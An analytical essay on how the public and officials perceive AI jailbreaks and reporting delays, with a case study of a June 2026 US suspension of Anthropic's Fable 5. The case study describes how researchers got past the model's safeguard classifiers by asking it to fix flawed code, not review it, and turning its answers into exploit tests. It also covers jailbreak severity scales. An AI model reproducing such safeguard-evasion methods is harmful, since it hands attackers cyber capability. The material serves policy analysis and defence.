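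Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions or in only one group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A delay in reporting can't explain this difference by itself, because the same vulnerabilities became public on the same dates for both groups. The groups may have read different accounts of them, or their views may have followed their parties' positions.

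### General worry is not a belief about safeguards

The recent survey questions most closely related to safeguards are about AI companies. Reuters found that 73% of people thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and a Pew survey described by The Next Web (2026) found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly.

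Someone could distrust Anthropic's leaders and still assume that Claude will refuse to help a poisoner, while an admirer of the company might know that chatbots can be jailbroken. Whether a chatbot will refuse also depends on the model, since FAR.AI found some much easier to jailbreak than others. A survey question about "AI companies" can't show whether people know this.

In July 2023, the Harris Poll surveyed 2,063 US adults for MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Only 39% thought AI technologies were safe and secure, down from 48% in November 2022. People began jailbreaking ChatGPT between the two surveys, but the drop can't be attributed to news about jailbreaks, because the public was also hearing about students cheating, job losses and the end of humanity. The question also covered every kind of AI.

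Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own, and they chose humans by 52% to 33%. Jailbreaks are one way for people to misuse AI, so they fall under the more common worry. The result doesn't show whether people expect a model's refusals to stop a criminal.

Officials and company buyers have more influence than the average voter over what AI systems are allowed to do. When Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023, many felt underprepared and poorly informed about AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Companies may have become more careful because they read about flaws like EchoLeak, or because they were buying more AI. Neither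 survey measured whether these decision-makers knew about a particular weakness.

### Is the public too calm before a report?

The claim that people are falsely reassured while a weakness is secret has no direct support. It can be true only if people think the model is safer than it is, and the polls above do not compare people's beliefs about a model with the results of a security test.

The polls give some reason to doubt it for the public as a whole, because most Americans already distrust AI companies. Some people also know from experience that chatbots can be manipulated, such as the users in Grosse and Ebert's UK survey who had tried to get around a refusal.

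False reassurance is more plausible among enthusiasts. In a survey of 1,330 US adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy AI users took a negative view of AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. This fits MacKenzie's prediction that committed users have the fewest doubts, but it may also be that people who like AI use it more. Heavy users with a positive view may also know about jailbreaks and think the benefits outweigh the risks.

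### Is the public too alarmed afterwards?

Experiments have found that hearing about an AI risk can increase concern. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test whether talk of human extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

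This result is mildly reassuring about selective coverage. If readers respond to jailbreaks in the same way, a sensational article about bioweapons won't necessarily make them forget about prompt injection. According to the summary, the result does not show what happens to institutions' attention and funding. A regulator with six staff may have to drop one problem to work on another, even if every staff member can worry about both.

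A much longer exposure had a large effect at Harvard, where people attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk, if advanced AI is developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, their estimates were already high when they arrived, and no comparison group attended a different talk. Someone who only glances at a headline will probably change their mind much less.

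Neither study can show that people became too alarmed, because nobody knows the correct probability of human extinction. Showing that would require a question with a known answer, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had in their 2015 experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants could rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, and those who had seen the model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. This was an overreaction, because it made their forecasts worse. However, the participants saw the errors themselves instead of reading about them, and the errors were wrong forecasts, not broken safeguards.

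Warnings that people see while using a chatbot seem to have subtler effects. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested such warnings in a preregistered study, with predictions recorded in advance. Participants' overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points between the two phases, a change far from statistically significant. Yet some said they had started to check individual answers more carefully. One still had fairly high trust but was "more aware of when something may require a second look".

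If news about jailbreaks works like that, it could have a useful effect that the flat polling results don't show. Someone who reads about prompt injection might keep using an AI assistant but stop letting it open emails from strangers. A poll that asked only how much they trusted AI would not detect this change.

In the analogous case of software security, the usual problem is that people react too little. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia examined the real passwords of 249 people, 63 of whom had accounts on websites that announced a breach. Only a third of the 63 changed their passwords on the breached site, and 13% did so within three months. Some of those who didn't had probably never heard about the breach, and others may not have cared about the account. Chatbot users can't fix a vulnerability by changing a password or installing a patch, so their main options are to use the chatbot less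 or give it less access.

Studies of broader AI risks directly support the claim that alarm rises after a report, but the claim that it rises too far relies on analogy, and the analogies support opposite conclusions.

### Do people go numb after many reports?

In the Harvard study, people who already knew more about existential risk changed their estimates less, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the change. They may have heard the arguments before and already taken them into account, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they had become numb to the risk. Someone who has known for years that smoking causes cancer won't be shocked by another lecture on it, but may still avoid smoking.

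The steady Quinnipiac results are equally hard to interpret. Half the public expected AI to do more harm than good in both March and September. People may have stopped paying attention to dramatic news, or they may have already formed an opinion that was consistent with it. The first explanation does not obviously fit the eight-point rise that Gallup found between 2025 and 2026.

The best evidence of numbness comes from computer warnings. In a 2015 study, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling after that. Warnings that look identical every time are an extreme case, though, since articles about jailbreaks at least have different headlines.

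The claim that newspaper readers become numb to reports of AI vulnerabilities rests entirely on analogy. To establish it, researchers would have to show that people underreact to a severe vulnerability because they have read about so many others. Showing that readers pay less attention to each new version of a known jailbreak, such as DAN, would not be enough, because that is good judgment.

### Why experts and the public disagree

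The difference between expert and public opinion may not measure how far the public is behind. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 experts who were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
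|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will probably benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public was more worried than experts on most of these questions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if hearing bad news first made experts more worried. There were some exceptions, such as truck driving, where 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Perhaps the experts knew something about truck driving that the public had not yet heard.

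Most of the gap between expert and public opinion probably has other causes. People who dislike AI seldom choose to work in it, and people whose careers benefit from AI have reason to be optimistic about it. Experts may also be thinking of medical research when they answer, while the public is thinking of customer service chatbots.

A reporting lag also can't explain why experts with access to the same research disagree. Among the experts McClain and colleagues surveyed, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

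There may be no single expert opinion for the public to catch up with. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% picked. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth when specialists rated severity.

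The experts in these surveys are not necessarily the practitioners who know about vulnerabilities before they are reported. A researcher who publishes on medical imaging may never have tried to jailbreak a model, and a hobbyist on Discord who does so every weekend would not have received the survey.

If a reporting lag causes a gap between what practitioners and the public believe, the gap should concern a fact that practitioners know and others don't, such as whether a certain jailbreak works on a certain model. It should also shrink when the news comes out. Suppose 90% of practitioners and 30% of newspaper readers think a model can be jailbroken. If the readers' figure rises to 80% after an article about the jailbreak, they were mostly missing information. If it stays at 30% even among those who read and understood the article, faster reporting would not have narrowed the gap.

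### An experiment that would test the delay

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) has part of the design needed to test how delayed reporting affects risk perception. Participants read about a hypothetical AI tool, and the researchers randomly assigned whether the description included a failure. Those who read only about the tool had to imagine what could go wrong, much as the public does before a weakness becomes news. The 48 conditions covered 12 kinds of failure, with two scenarios for each and two versions of each scenario. But the tool had no measured failure rate, so participants' estimates of how likely a failure was couldn't be checked for accuracy. Each person also saw only one scenario, so the study didn't vary when people heard about a problem.

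Researchers could study timing by sending participants a weekly news digest about an invented chatbot for eight weeks. In the story, a jailbreak works on half of all attempts until the developer fixes it completely at the end of week 5. Some participants read about the jailbreak in week 1 and others in week 4. Half of each group reads about the fix in week 6, and the other half never does. A fifth group reads only unrelated news about the company. Everyone sees the same ordinary conversations with the chatbot.

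Every week, participants estimate how many of 100 skilled attempts to get past the chatbot's safeguards would succeed. The right answer is 50 for the first five weeks and zero afterwards, so the researchers can calculate each person's error. They should also ask whether participants would let the chatbot read their email, because people may change their behaviour without changing their stated trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health advice from chatbots, usefully separates overall trust, preference for the chatbot over an existing alternative, and confidence in judging when to rely on it.

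The group that reads no jailbreak news would be the most informative. If its members guess that 50 out of 100 attempts would succeed, then the absence of news doesn't reassure people, and a reporting delay does little to mislead them. If they guess 5, the delay leaves them much too calm. The groups that never hear about the fix would show how much false alarm remains by week 8.

The experiment would need a few thousand people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is 16 divided by the square of the smallest difference worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. For a fairly small difference of 0.2:

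16 ÷ 0.2² = 400

With five groups, 2,000 people would have to finish the study, so about 3,000 would have to start if a third drop out. To test for numbness, the researchers could have additional groups read zero, two or ten stories about trivial jailbreaks, then show everyone the same story about a severe one. If trivial stories numb people, the group that read ten would react less to the severe jailbreak than the group that read none, but if people only learn to ignore trivial jailbreaks, all the groups would react equally strongly.

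People may not care much about a chatbot that doesn't exist, so the results are worth checking against real news. A pollster could ask the same panel about two real chatbots every week and wait for a newspaper to report a jailbreak that works on only one of them. If the share of people who think that chatbot can be broken then rose by 15 points, and the share who think the other can be broken rose by 10, much of the alarm would have spread to a product that the jailbreak didn't affect, as it did with the French cheese.

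## A regulator's judgment examined: the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

An official who misjudges an AI vulnerability can affect far more people than a newspaper reader who makes the same mistake. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, three days after their release, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The apparent reason was a jailbreak. Officials had heard about it almost immediately, so if they misjudged it, a long reporting lag was not the cause.

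### From launch to shutdown

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Since April, Anthropic had given an earlier version only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. On Tuesday 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners, and it released Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to the public. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

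On 10 June Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied this, saying that some of the answers Pliny had posted didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Pliny had coaxed the model past its refusals, which is possible with nearly every model, but Anthropic held that a real jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Many practitioners use the word more broadly, so the two sides could disagree about whether this was a jailbreak even if they agreed about what Pliny had done.

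The second report came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

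Amazon has said little publicly. A spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details, so it is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

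On Friday 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and it refused. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, under laws that restrict exports of sensitive technology. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to transfer either model to another country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and some of its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

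### What Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do

The fullest outside description of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then, with some manual work, turned its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

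Moussouris thinks defenders need this kind of help, and she denies that the researchers bypassed anything. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for a way into a system. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes Moussouris herself as saying that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails".

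Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that there was a bypass but argues that it was minor. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique bypassed the classifiers within that margin but did not give access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous.

In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such a "proof of concept" to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers can use it as a blueprint. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that this ability seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux, a very large operating system, and ask it to find every security bug. Amazon didn't claim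 that Fable 5 could do this. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks without human help.

Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right way to judge severity, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result.

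Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 a couple of days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories, who included security staff at Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom, argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said they already used other models for this work.

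The signatories' opinion is good evidence of what security professionals consider normal, but much weaker evidence about Amazon's report, because Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read it. Stamos had at least spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

### Where the two accounts differ

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, gave the government's side on X that weekend. He wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks called the problem serious but easy to resolve.

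| Point in dispute | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | Access to dangerous hacking abilities |
| Warning before the order | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat | Hours of talks, starting early on Friday |
| Anthropic's response | A narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a model | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model |
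| Other companies' models | Several can do the same things | None has reached the level of Mythos |

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers obtained something the safeguards should have blocked, and that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until the order arrived. No one disputes that Anthropic warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable.

Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak is hard to assess without knowing how long Amodei had. Anthropic later needed about two weeks to review the evidence and train a better classifier with the government's help. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, Anthropic had no realistic way to fix the jailbreak in time, but it could have withdrawn the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order, and accused the company of being "overly confident" and of a "lack of seriousness".

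That complaint is about Anthropic's attitude as much as its model. It fits Slovic's idea of signal value. Anthropic may have meant its calm response as reassurance that the jailbreak was minor, but officials apparently took it as a sign that the company would be careless about a major one.

### Did politics decide it?

Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" unless autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance were excluded. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to a US business before, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks had also accused the company of exaggerating AI's dangers to get regulation that would benefit it.

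Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" motivated the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her hadn't helped. Her politics have no bearing on whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

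Some officials also had a reason to act that had little to do with Amazon or the Pentagon contract. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list due to receive Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had links to China. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

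This could explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from those organisations. Some officials may already have wanted the controls and seen Amazon's report as an opportunity to impose them. The available evidence doesn't show how much hostility to Anthropic also influenced them.

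In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and the names of those who had assessed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had relied on powers that weren't designed for AI systems available to the public online.

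### The return on 1 July

Lutnick began to relax the controls on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been available to the public for a little over three days before the suspension, which lasted more than 18 days.

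Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats both claims and attributes them to Anthropic.

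Sacks was right that Anthropic could block the jailbreak, but Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris had correctly predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and now get weaker help from Fable 5. Nobody has published figures on how many attacks the new classifier prevents or how many repairs it delays, so it is unclear whether the change was worthwhile.

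Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and its reports on misuse before it publishes them. Officials should therefore hear about future jailbreaks sooner, though the promises don't require anyone to tell the public sooner.

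### A severity scale from 0 to 4

During the dispute, neither side had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

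The rater first scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Existing tools do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work for? | One particular flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
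| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted finder | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses an expert hacker but require a user extremely good at manipulating language models. Such a jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease.

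The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The rater can't lower that level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon. If the score for capability gain is zero, however, the rater stops there and the jailbreak gets a 0, even if it is public, easy to use and effective against many targets.

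#### The same answer in two different years

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that programmers had built into an enormous amount of software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, since an attacker would have had a way into computers around the world that their owners didn't know about. The jailbreak would have received a severe rating.

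Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same old code. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing, and both the capability gain score and the final level are zero. The model gives the same answer in both cases, and only the other available tools have changed.

If Anthropic's tests of the other models were accurate, Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored zero for capability gain on 12 June. The other three axes wouldn't have mattered. To justify a higher level, officials would have had to name something that Fable 5 could do under Amazon's technique but the other models couldn't. They might have had evidence of that, but they haven't published any.

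### Who should do the scoring?

A developer has an incentive to give jailbreaks of its own models low scores. In June, Anthropic chose which models to compare with Fable 5, ran the tests and announced the result, which would have reduced the jailbreak's score to zero under the draft scale. The rule against lowering a level restrains a developer only if somebody else checks the scores on the four axes.

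The scale also makes each company's score depend on its competitors. If another developer releases a model with similar hacking abilities and hardly any safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a lower severity score. That is sensible for deciding whether to switch off Fable 5, because attackers could use the other model instead. But if there were ten such models, hospitals could be in much greater danger even though every new jailbreak scored zero.

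A rival scale handles this differently. 0DIN runs a bug bounty for AI vulnerabilities, and 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for a score from 0 to 10. Two of its four parts, worth 40% of the total, depend on the proportion of vendors and models that the jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that works on everything 0DIN tests gets 4 points for that alone:

10 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 4

The same jailbreak might score lower on the CJS scale if, because it works everywhere, attackers can get equally good answers from another model. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, while the CJS score is more useful for deciding whether one model is unusually dangerous. A journalist who reported either score without explaining what it measures could easily mislead readers.

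CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the government, through CAISI and the NSA, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry, rate their severity and decide when to make them public. This would remove the developers' conflict of interest, but the NSA might not look neutral either if, as the Post reported, it had wanted controls on Anthropic's models before anyone had jailbroken Fable 5. Government raters could also make the reporting lag longer, since the aim of minimising security risk gives them no reason to publish early.

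The published CJS scale is an early draft, and Anthropic has invited criticism of it. No company or regulator has to follow it. It covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would need a different scale.

### Fast news without a shared baseline

Newspapers covered the order on the evening of 12 June, so the reporting lag was at most three days if Amazon's researchers first got past the safeguards after the launch on 9 June. The lag for EchoLeak, which went through the normal software process, was about five months.

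Information about severity came out more slowly. On 12 June the public learned that the government considered two models a security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the same evening that other models could do the same things, but readers could not check this. Moussouris described the report three days later. On 30 June, when the controls were no longer in place, Anthropic published the list of models it had compared. For those 18 days, people who wanted to judge the decision had very little evidence, despite plenty of news.

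Practitioners already expected every model to have some jailbreaks, as every system AISI had tested did, so they learned little from the discovery of one. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that eleven jailbreaks from the company's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 on launch day. 0DIN sells AI security services and wrongly treats Pliny's jailbreak as the cause of the order, but its count shows how unremarkable practitioners would have found a twelfth.

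Officials seem to have used a different standard. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, the officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would halt almost all releases of leading models. By 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a shared method for judging which future jailbreaks posed a serious danger, so both had apparently recognised that they lacked one.

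The order may also delay future reports, as Pliny's decision in July to withhold a technique suggests. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

### Was caution right anyway?

Officials had good reasons to be cautious on 12 June. They had a warning from a company that knew Anthropic well and had billions of dollars invested in it. The model behind Fable 5 was the best hacking tool in existence, and researchers had got past part of its safeguards within days. Anthropic gave an assurance that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but someone still could. AI Frontiers has since reported a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's automated tests had found none in that model. It also argues that narrow jailbreaks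 can be dangerous in high-risk fields.

Officials may have had secret information too. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

An invented calculation shows why the comparison with other models matters so much. Suppose that shutting down Fable 5 costs society 1 unit and a major cyberattack would cost 1,000. If officials think there is a 1% chance that somebody will use the jailbreak for such an attack, the expected harm is 10 units:

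0.01 × 1,000 = 10

A shutdown looks like a bargain, and it would still look like one if the chance were only 0.2%. But suppose there is a 95% chance that anyone capable of the attack could carry it out with GPT-5.5 or Kimi instead. The shutdown then prevents only a twentieth of the expected harm:

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

That is less than the cost of the shutdown, even without counting the flaws defenders would have fixed with Fable 5. Someone can therefore be extremely worried about cyberattacks and still think the order was a mistake. Officials who believed Fable 5 was giving attackers something they could not get elsewhere would conclude the opposite from the same figures.

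On Friday they couldn't be sure which was true. Anthropic had told them that other models could do the same, but it was not a neutral source. A short pause to let CAISI check would have been reasonable. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it already had people who knew the system. Comparing it with a few public models need not have taken 18 days.

The terms of Fable 5's return also weaken the case for the original order. The government let the model back with one technique mostly blocked, although Anthropic still expected people to find other narrow jailbreaks. If even one narrow jailbreak were intolerable, the model should have stayed offline. Officials did get a better classifier and promises of earlier access, which may be worth having, but they accepted roughly the level of risk that practitioners had expected from the start.

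A shared severity scale might have settled the argument over Amazon's report within a few days. It would have helped less with Mythos 5, because the government was worried about which organisations had the model, such as a telephone company in Seoul, and scoring a jailbreak of Fable 5 could not have shown whether to trust them.
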